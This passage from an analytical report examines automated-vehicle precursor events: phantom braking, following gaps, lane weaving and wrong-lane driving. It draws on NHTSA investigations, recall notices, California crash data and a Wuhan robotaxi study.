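At Cruise's ratio, 25,900 reports would have come with about 34 crashes, so luck cannot explain the difference between the two companies.

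The denominators, however, measure different things. Cruise's software logged every stop above a threshold, including stops for real hazards, and the company handed over the whole list. Tesla's figure counts reports from owners who were annoyed or frightened enough to complain, mostly about partial slowdowns. An owner might report ten slowdowns in one complaint or never complain at all, so the number of phantom brakings behind the 25,900 reports is unknown. It is probably much larger, which would make the probability of a crash per event even lower than the table suggests.

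Cruise's figure may understate the crash risk of unjustified braking because it also counts justified stops. If half of the 7,632 events were proper responses to real hazards, and all ten crashes followed the other half, the ratio for unjustified braking would be 26 crashes per 10,000 events.

The crash counts in these ratios are also uncertain. A Tesla owner whose car slowed for no reason and was hit from behind may have settled with the other driver's insurer and never contacted Tesla or NHTSA. But about 16 such crashes would have to be missing for Tesla's ratio to reach even the bottom of Cruise's range. That many could have happened among 695,000 cars, but it is less likely that so many owners would have stayed silent during a well-publicised investigation in which thousands of others reported slowdowns that did no damage.

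Some of the Cruise crashes may not be among the events the company reported. Cruise supplied 7,626 events and NHTSA had ten crash reports, but the combined total without duplicates is 7,632, which suggests that only four of the ten crashes were in Cruise's list. The other six may have involved braking below the threshold or outside the period the list covered. This is uncertain, because the same table lists all ten crashes as known to the manufacturer. If only four crashes match the events, the ratio of crashes to events falls to about 5 per 10,000.

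The Tesla reports are also not independent of each other. NHTSA counts 3,547 unique vehicles in its table but does not explain which reports the count covers. If it covers all 25,900, the average car appears about seven times, and the reports contain less information than the rule of three assumes. An owner who kept using the system after six slowdowns had probably learned to keep a foot near the accelerator.

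Complaints made directly to NHTSA allow a fairer comparison between Tesla and Honda. The agency had 1,182 about Tesla and 1,294 about the Honda CR-V and Accord, made on the same form in overlapping years. None of the Tesla complaints alleged a crash, whereas about 28 would have at Honda's rate. Publicity may have brought in many mild complaints about Tesla and so lowered the share alleging a crash. But Honda's complaints also grew nearly fivefold after its investigation opened, and the share alleging a crash hardly changed, from 2.2 to 2.4 per cent.

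The more likely explanation is that the two systems brake differently. Tesla's cruise control slowed the car by 10 to 20 mph, and the driver could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. Emergency braking is designed to slow a car as much as possible in the time available, and people find it hard to override, as the simulator drivers did.

### How much gap a slowdown costs

The earlier formula, gap lost = τ × Δv, helps to explain why the Tesla slowdowns led to no known crash. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, a 15 mph slowdown shortens the gap by about 10 metres, and a full stop from 70 mph shortens it by about 47 metres.

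A driver who follows at a time gap h has h × v metres to lose, where v is the speed of both cars. The two cars touch when the loss reaches that figure, so the longest delay the driver can afford is

longest delay = h × v / Δv

where Δv is the speed the front car loses. At 70 mph this gives:

| Speed lost | Gap lost with a 1.5-second delay | Longest delay, half a second behind | Longest delay, one second behind |
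|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 7 m | 3.5 s | 7 s |
| 15 mph | 10 m | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| 20 mph | 13 m | 1.8 s | 3.5 s |
| 70 mph (full stop) | 47 m | 0.5 s | 1 s |

When the front car stops completely, the driver behind has to react within the time gap between the cars to avoid a crash, whatever their speed. A driver half a second behind would have to react in half a second, which hardly anybody does. If the front car slows by only 15 mph, the same driver has more than two seconds to react.

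This fits NHTSA's conclusion that the Tesla slowdowns did not shorten the following driver's gap enough to cause a collision, but the margin is small at the upper end of the typical range. A tailgater half a second behind at 70 mph starts with a gap of about 16 metres. If the Tesla slows by 20 mph and the tailgater reacts 1.5 seconds later, only about 2 metres remain, assuming the tailgater brakes as hard as the Tesla did. Few drivers will brake that hard if the Tesla loses the 20 mph in one second.

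A robotaxi on a city street drives more slowly than the Teslas did, but it can lose more speed when it brakes. If it stops from 25 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of only 11 metres, and will travel about 17 metres before braking if they take 1.5 seconds to react. The impact will be at a lower speed than on a motorway, but a cyclist or motorcyclist can still be badly hurt. NHTSA did not publish how much speed the Cruise cars lost in the ten crashes, so a larger loss of speed is only a plausible reason for the contrast with Tesla.

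The calculation gets much worse when the follower is moving faster than the car in front, as a motorcyclist preparing to overtake usually is. If the follower travels at u and the front car at v, and both brake to a stop at a rate a, the follower needs a starting gap of

gap needed = u × τ + (u² − v²) / (2a)

where τ is the delay. Take a taxi at 10 metres per second (22 mph), braking at 6 m/s², and a delay of 1.5 seconds. A follower at the same speed needs 15 metres. A motorcyclist at 15 metres per second (34 mph) needs 33. A rider who expects the taxi to keep moving has no reason to leave that much room, and this is roughly what happened in Las Vegas.

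### 452 events in Wuhan

The American documents don't describe ordinary hard stops, those that lead to no complaint or crash. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, collected some by sending observers to ride in driverless taxis in an economic development zone in Wuhan, China, where the taxis ran commercially. The observers rode by day and night, on weekdays and weekends, over two weeks. They logged each event on a phone app that records routes, noting its type, place, time and apparent cause.

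Of the 452 recorded events, 367 were emergency braking and 85 were disengagements. Traffic congestion was the main cause of the disengagements. The emergency braking had three main causes: too little space to another vehicle, conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles that rushed in front of the taxi.

He and colleagues then used association rules to search for conditions that went with each cause. Each rule links a set of conditions, such as night-time on a road with a central median, to a cause. The rule's confidence is the share of events under those conditions that had that cause. Its lift is the confidence divided by the cause's share of all events, so a lift of 2 means the cause is twice as common under those conditions as overall.

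One can work backwards from these figures to the causes themselves. A rule for braking to keep a safe space, at night on a stretch of road with a median and no traffic control, has a confidence of 0.75 and a lift of 2.042. Then

share of all events = confidence / lift = 0.75 / 2.042 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives about 32 per cent for rushing vehicles and 17 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists. The remaining 14 per cent presumably have other causes, such as congestion. The decimals in the percentages fit a total of 452 events but not the 367 emergency braking events alone, so the shares cover braking and disengagements together. The three causes account for about 388 events, which is also more than 367.

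All of these causes are outside the car, and the study has no category for braking at nothing. The Wuhan taxis may still have braked for phantoms. An observer in the back seat cannot see what the software detected, and if required to enter a cause, will probably find one, since a busy street almost always has a cyclist or car nearby. The paper does mention "ghost" pedestrians and vehicles on roads with medians, but these appear to be real people and cars that emerge suddenly from behind an obstruction.

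Most of the Wuhan events therefore look like responses to traffic, and some may have prevented a collision. How many is unclear, because a cautious taxi will also brake hard when a human driver would have slowed gently. The study has no count of trips or miles, so it gives no rate of braking.

Clear weather, weekdays and roads with five or six lanes appear often in the rules for all three causes, and He and colleagues conclude that emergency braking is prone to occur in these conditions. But the same conditions would dominate any list of events if the taxis did most of their driving in them.

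He and colleagues suggest that human drivers may behave aggressively towards automated cars on multilane roads, which would help to explain the rushing vehicles, but their questionnaire offers little support for this. They asked 194 drivers how likely they were to push past or cut in, for example when following a car that keeps yielding. In the first five scenarios, the average aggression score towards automated cars was equal to or slightly below the score towards human-driven ones. However, people may drive more aggressively than they report.

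### How often automated cars are struck from behind

If sudden braking causes crashes, cars that brake suddenly should get hit from behind more often than other cars. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a finding that 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, a share it describes as disproportionate. The figure may not apply to all crashes, because the title of the underlying paper refers to crashes at intersections, where rear-end collisions are common anyway.

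Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a ChatGPT model to extract data from 970 California crash reports dated October 2014 to March 2026. The largest class (266 crashes, 27.4 per cent) consisted of rear-end crashes in which the automated car had apparently stopped. This share is lower than 58 per cent partly because the class seems to exclude rear-end crashes in which the automated car was moving. The study also covers more years and more fleets.

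The share of a company's crashes that are front-to-rear is a poor measure of how often its cars get hit. Waymo's share is also high, but it has only 0.32 such crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.62 for human drivers.

Waymo's figure is the best available comparison per mile, and it gives no sign that the company's cars get struck unusually often. But it is an imperfect test of sudden braking because it counts all front-to-rear injury crashes, including any in which the Waymo car ran into somebody else. A careful car should rarely do that, so the rate at which others hit Waymo's cars may be closer to the human rate than the overall 48 per cent reduction suggests. For example, if the human driver was hit in half of the 169 expected crashes, and the Waymo car was hit in nearly all of Waymo's 88, the two rates would be about equal.

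The comparison also fails to separate crashes after a hard stop from crashes at a red light. A better test would compare how often other drivers hit automated and human-driven cars that were slowing equally hard on the same roads. If automated cars brake for reasons that people behind cannot see, they should do worse in this comparison even if they do better overall.

The rear-end crashes do seem milder than most. He and colleagues also analysed 290 California reports from 2019 to 2022, and in their model broadside, sideswipe and head-on collisions raised the predicted chance of vehicle damage, while rear-end collisions did not. This is weak evidence, because only 31 of the 290 crashes caused no damage and the researchers had to add synthetic examples to balance the data. The analysis also does not cover injuries, which are the main concern when the following road user is a cyclist or motorcyclist.

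### What California's braking reports could add

California's 2026 rule requires test fleets to report hard stops on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, and should produce the first regular government record of such events. Companies must submit each month's braking reports by the 30th of the following month, according to the California DMV. The requirement took effect on August 26, 2026, so the department should have received the reports for September and October. It does not appear to have published any counts by early December.

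The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the object that triggered the braking but none for the vehicle behind, so the reports will not allow anyone to calculate the gap between the two vehicles. A hard stop with a motorcycle ten metres behind will look the same as one on an empty road. In the Cruise and Zoox crashes, the most important fact was who was following and how closely.

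The template also has no column for whether a collision followed. But it records the vehicle's identification number and the date and time, and companies must submit collision reports to the same department. By matching the two sets of records, the department could work out what share of reported stops ended in a crash, using the same definition of a stop for every company. No other regulator has published this share for more than one fleet.

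California's test fleets may be just large enough to estimate how often a reportable stop involves a crash. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). If they had one reportable stop per 1,000 miles, a rate assumed for illustration, they would have about 9,000 a year, and at Cruise's ratio about 12 of those would involve a crash. After a year, the department's estimate would be about as precise as the one from Cruise, and the top of its 95 per cent range would still be four times the bottom.

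Studying each company separately would take much longer. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and 6 with permits to test without one, so most would have no crash to compare with their braking.

The location column could be useful sooner, because it can be analysed without waiting for crashes. Companies must give latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which identifies a spot to within about ten metres. If one company's cars keep braking hard at the same spot for an object that other companies' cars don't brake for, either that company's software has a fault there or the others are failing to detect a hazard. An engineer could visit the spot to investigate.

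## Snaking and wrong routes in road tests, investigations and crash reports

A threshold set to detect hard braking will miss a car that sways in its lane or turns the wrong way. Evidence on these two events comes instead from test drivers' notes on each mistake, NHTSA's case files, and crash reports that researchers have coded step by step. This evidence is much better for cars in the wrong lane than for cars that weave.

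### Lane errors on test drives

In 2020 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, drove five cars with Level 2 systems for about 4,000 miles on public roads. Its researchers recorded a problem every 8 miles on average, and 73 per cent of the problems were lane departures or erratic positions in the lane. That works out to about one lane error every 11 miles.

The software in new cars has changed a lot since then, so the rate is out of date, but it gives an idea of scale. Human drivers in the US have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. Over that distance, a car making one lane error every 11 miles would make about 48,000. If only one in 48,000 led to a reported crash, lane errors alone would give the car the same crash rate as a human driver. A test with 365 errors is too small to measure a probability that low. Even if all 365 ended safely, the upper limit on the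 share that end in a crash would be 0.8 per cent, about 400 times higher than one in 48,000.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found something closer to snaking in 2018. Its engineers drove five cars over each of three hills six times. A Tesla Model S stayed in its lane in 5 of 18 trials, and as it came over the crest it swerved left and right until it detected the lane again. On curves it stayed in its lane in 17 of 18 trials. A badly tuned steering controller should have caused trouble on both hills and curves, so the car more likely failed to detect the lane lines at the top of the hill.

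Average sway is a poor basis for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. On the figures given earlier for sway and lane width, a typical driver has about five standard deviations to spare on each side of a motorway lane. If lane position followed a normal distribution, people would be over the line less than a millionth of the time. They cross it far more often than that, presumably because they look away or doze off. Average sway is therefore a poor guide to the lapses that take a car off the road, and a fleet that sways more than people do might still leave its lane less often. A better comparison would count unintended line crossings per 1,000 miles for both, on the same roads.

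Neither road test tracked whether its cars later crashed. The naturalistic study of Level 2 owners described earlier recorded only five crashes, all minor. These studies show that some systems wandered, but none links the wandering to a later crash, so they provide only thin evidence that snaking is a precursor.

Fatal crashes after a lane departure could help link snaking to crashes if the public could read the details. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of its account is redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had the same problem with three further deaths. "Engaged" in these filings means that the system was on at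 some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it doesn't establish who was steering at the end. The public record would look the same whether the car had been weaving for ten miles or had held its lane until the last second.

### Supervised Teslas in the wrong lane

NHTSA has much more on route deviation, although it files these cases under traffic violations. In NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas on October 7, 2025, the agency counted 58 incidents. Fourteen were crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The agency broke the reports down by what the car did:

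| What the car did | Owners' complaints | Media reports | Company crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through or misread a red light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The table's counts add up to 58 only by coincidence, because some complaints allege more than one kind of failure and others fit none of the rows.

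Only the second and third rows are route deviations. Crash reports accompanied 4 of the 11 cases of using the wrong lane at a junction and 2 of the 22 cases of driving on the wrong side of the road. This is the opposite of what one might expect, though with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. If the gap is real, the reason may be that the opposing lane is often empty, whereas a car that goes straight on from a turn-only lane can cut across a car alongside it.

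These shares also overstate the danger, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not harmless mistakes. Owners' complaints are a fairer basis for comparison with phantom braking. Three of the 44 complaints about traffic violations alleged a crash (7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19), compared with none of the 1,182 complaints about phantom braking. However, owners may report a wrong lane only when it frightened them. For the true shares to be equal, owners would have had to leave more than 1,100 harmless violations unreported, which is quite possible among 2.9 million cars.

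NHTSA's main concern is whether the car acts too quickly for its driver to supervise it. Some of the cars appeared to change into an opposing lane with little notice. In a smooth lane change lasting five seconds, a car whose wheels start 0.9 metres from the line reaches it after about 1.8 seconds. Until then, a change into oncoming traffic feels the same as a change into a lawful lane, so the driver has no reason to take the wheel unless the car displays its plan and the driver is looking at the display. In the simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers who expected the car to fail still took 1.3 seconds on average to respond to a fast drift.

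The red-light reports include the best sign in the file that such faults repeat. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Some of the cars in the crash reports seem to have stopped properly at a red light and then driven off while it was still red. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at the Joppa intersection, but whether other junctions are safer depends on what it changed. If it only corrected the map of that intersection, the reports from Joppa would end but any weakness in reading signals would remain.

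Two months later the file had grown to 62 complaints and 14 company crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with the system on, which are needed to turn these counts into rates. For each crash, NHTSA also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, covering what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Those details would show whether the car misread an arrow on the road or read it correctly and chose the wrong lane anyway. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The investigation was still running in March 2026, according to Electrek.

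### Robotaxis in the wrong place

On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its data for similar events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company's recall notice, reports 62 cases up to December 5 in which a vehicle crossed a lane line at or near an intersection without needing to. None led to a collision. Zoox still recalled the software in all 332 vehicles, so it treated the crossings as warning signs without waiting for a crash, which it had not done with its braking problem.

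Zoox found several causes of the lane crossings. The software sometimes mislabelled other vehicles as double-parked, and presumably pulled out to pass cars that were only waiting in traffic. Some crossings followed unexpected changes of route, and others were clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction. An update in November dealt with some of the events, and Zoox needed another in December to address more of the causes. Because different faults led to the same outcome, a single count of lane crossings would have shown a partial improvement but not which fault remained.

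Sixty-two harmless crossings are also compatible with a fairly dangerous habit. By the calculation used earlier for events without a crash, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/62) ≈ 0.047

or about one crash in 21 crossings. The notice has no mileage, so it gives no rate per mile either.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began resuming freeway trips on June 25 with new software.

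According to the recall notice, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility involves a trade-off similar to the one in phantom braking, since giving more weight to avoiding one hazard can steer the car into another. The remedy gives construction zones more weight and slows the cars when they may be in one.

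The 13 entries fall on only three dates and are not independent. Seven cars with the same software met the same kind of site on the same day, and probably all misjudged it for the same reason. If the cones had led to a trench, several cars might have reached it before anyone at Waymo noticed the pattern. An analyst who treats the entries as independent will be too confident about the risk, as would one who did the same with several complaints about a single Tesla.

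An earlier Waymo investigation covered route deviations and other faults. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 after 22 reports. The agency's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) lists driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby among the behaviours under investigation, along with hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles. The opposing-lane cases came from public reports, because Waymo did not have to report incidents without a collision. NHTSA also asked how Waymo decides when a car may use an opposing lane. Drivers sometimes have to use one, for example to pass a double-parked lorry on a narrow street.

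The agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, when it closed the case in July 2025, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, on the consumer site CarComplaints. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the two recalls the agency cited dealt with a utility pole and with barriers such as chains and gates. Neither was about the opposing lane. Crashes made up 30 per cent of the reports, but that share mostly reflects cars that hit things, so it is a poor estimate for wrong-way driving.

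NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) opened an investigation of Avride, which operates some of its cars on Uber's platform in Dallas. Videos of the 16 crashes in the investigation show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and striking objects that stuck out into the lane. One person reported a minor injury. Every car had an employee supervising from the driver's seat, which did not prevent these crashes but may have prevented others.

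Put side by side, the files have very different shares of crashes:

| Case | How the events came to light | Events | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox lane crossings | Company searched its own data | 62 | 0 |
| Waymo construction zones | Company reviewed its own events | At least 13 | None listed |
| Tesla traffic violations (at opening) | Complaints, media and crash reports | 58 | 14 |
| Waymo unexpected behaviour | Crash reports, public reports and data from Waymo | 367 | 109 |
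| Avride | Crash reports only | 16 | 16 |

The share of events that were crashes ranges from zero to 100 per cent, and much of that variation comes from how each file began. Companies that searched their own logs found many harmless events, while NHTSA found only crashes when it started from crash reports. The table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the four fleets.

### Detours and conflicts

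All of these files concern cars that broke a rule or entered a space where they did not belong. They do not include cars that only missed an exit and drove two miles further, so they cannot show what share of route deviations is dangerous. The large majority are probably harmless, because a wrong but lawful turn puts the car in a lane where other drivers expect to see cars.

The danger depends on who has to react, and how far away they are. Take the Zoox robotaxi that stopped in front of the oncoming lane. A driver coming the other way at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², needs

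13.4 × 1.5 + 13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 35 metres

to stop. On a straight, well-lit street that is easy. Just after a bend or behind a parked van it may not be. If the robotaxi is instead driving towards the other car at the same speed, and also takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the two need 70 metres between them. A robotaxi that does not know it is on the wrong side will not brake until it recognises the oncoming car as a threat.

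The "unexpected routing changes" in Zoox's list show how a detour can turn into a conflict. A route change halfway through a turn leaves the car heading for the wrong lane. The same happened to the Tesla owner in the Delft interviews whose car missed a left turn and then swung across several lanes. If the software instead carried on and found another route, the passenger would lose a few minutes and nobody outside the car would have to react. For such software, more detours can therefore mean fewer crashes, so a raw count of wrong turns is a poor safety measure.

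### Working back from the crash

Starting from crashes avoids the problem of unreported harmless events, but includes only the cases that ended badly. In *A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS Involved Crashes*, Yan, Huang and He used the narratives that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and November 2022, and coded each one as a sequence of events. For example, one report described a car that was driving straight when its wheels allegedly locked and it hit a concrete barrier. They coded it as "proceeding", "malfunction", "hit object".

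The researchers then measured the distance between chains. A missing event adds 1 point, swapping one event for another of the same kind adds 2, and swapping a crash event for something that happened before a crash adds 3. Suppose that in one chain the automated car proceeds, another vehicle breaks a rule, and the automated car turns right and hits a third vehicle. In the other, the automated car proceeds, its driver takes over, another vehicle breaks a rule and the two collide. The takeover and the right turn each add 1 and the different collisions add 2, so the distance is 4. A clustering program grouped chains that were close together into five patterns. In the largest, which covers 66 of the 202 crashes, the car stopped and was then hit.

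For route deviation the first event in each chain is more useful than the patterns. Adding up the chains that Yan and colleagues list gives:

| First event in the chain | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car proceeding | 90 | 45% |
| Automated car stopped | 62 | 31% |
| Automated car turning left or right | 24 | 12% |
| Automated car slowing | 13 | 6% |
| Automated car merging left or right | 6 | 3% |
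| Anything else | 7 | 3% |

A turn or a sideways move by the automated car came first in 30 crashes, or about 15 per cent. Route deviation accounts for at most that share, because the code for a left turn is the same whether or not the car was in the correct lane. Across all five of the researchers' crash patterns, a turn or merge appears in nearly the same share of chains for driver assistance (15 of 92) as for automated driving systems (16 of 110). The researchers describe turns and merges as frequent in driver-assistance crashes, which is true within one of the five patterns.

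In the 202 chains, the code for a rule violation by the automated car appears once, and the code for a violation by the other party appears 24 times. Automated cars may well break fewer rules than the people around them. But manufacturers and operators write these narratives, and a company has more reason to mention another driver running a red light than its own car making an illegal turn.

The scheme has no code for drifting out of a lane, so snaking doesn't appear in it. A car that weaves and then hits a barrier is coded as "proceeding, hit object". In 20 crashes the automated car was proceeding and hit an object, and 17 of them involved driver assistance. Crashes of this kind made up 18 per cent of the driver-assistance crashes, against 3 per cent for automated driving systems. Some of the 17 cars may have drifted off the road, and others may have hit something lying in their lane. In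 seven of the 20 crashes, the narrative mentions a distracted driver or a mistake by the driver. Another 15 crashes, in which both vehicles were proceeding, could also include drifts into the next lane. The gap between the two kinds of system could mean that lane errors matter more in driver assistance, but owners using driver assistance at higher speeds would explain it equally well.

The odds of an injury were about 8 times as high in crashes that began with the automated car's own manoeuvre as in crashes that followed a manoeuvre by the other party, with a 95 per cent range from 2 to 30. That range is wide, the first group includes cars that were only slowing down, and the researchers filled in missing values by computer because only 48 of the 202 reports were complete.

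Withheld narratives are a bigger problem than missing values. After removing duplicates, Yan and colleagues had 697 driver-assistance crashes, but companies had kept the narrative confidential in 555 of them. Companies had also withheld it in 80 of the 357 crashes involving automated driving systems. The final sample covers 13 per cent of the driver-assistance crashes. If one manufacturer withholds all its narratives, the patterns found will leave out any faults particular to its cars.

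California's crash form has separate boxes for changing lanes, crossing into the opposite lane, travelling the wrong way and running off the road. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 322 crashes from these forms, dated between April 2018 and January 2024, and sorted them automatically into 24 scenarios with 98.1 per cent accuracy. They chose rear-end and intersection crashes for closer study, but not lane departures. About 62 per cent of the crashes happened at an intersection or approaching one. They identified habitual violations and expectations about what others would do as the significant causes of the intersection crashes.

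Including only crashes that happened in autonomous mode may undercount lane errors. If a test car drifted towards the kerb, and the test driver grabbed the wheel and clipped a parked van a second later, the form could record the car as no longer driving itself, which would exclude the crash. The more alert the test drivers were, the more of these crashes would be missed.

### Episodes that never reach a report

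Both studies begin only a few seconds before impact. If a car weaved at the same bend every morning for a month and left the road on the thirtieth, the crash report would cover only that last morning. Even the 30-second timeline that NHTSA requested from Tesla would miss the 29 earlier warnings. In June 2025, NHTSA also moved its reporting threshold for driverless cars closer to the one for police-reported crashes, so companies no longer have to report every minor contact. This makes comparisons with human drivers fairer but leaves out some of the mildest collisions, which are the most likely to resemble harmless episodes.

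Regulators sometimes have to infer incidents that are missing from their records. In 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus while students were getting off. Because Waymo was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before. The same reasoning holds for any error that a camera happens to catch. If bystanders record one in 20 such errors, there are about 19 unrecorded errors for each recorded one.

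As with Heinrich's ratio, there may also be few harmless episodes before the first crash. If one crossing in 21 ended in a crash, which is the upper limit for Zoox, about one in five fleets that crossed this way would crash within their first five crossings.

Matching harmless events to crashes by software and location is the practical way to find out whether the same fault caused both. In its traffic-violation case, NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version, map version and coordinates of every complaint, claim and crash. With this data, an investigator could check whether the same software had made the same mistake at the same junction, without hitting anyone, before each wrong-lane crash. No comparable data exist for snaking, because owners rarely file a complaint about a car that swayed a little and then straightened up.
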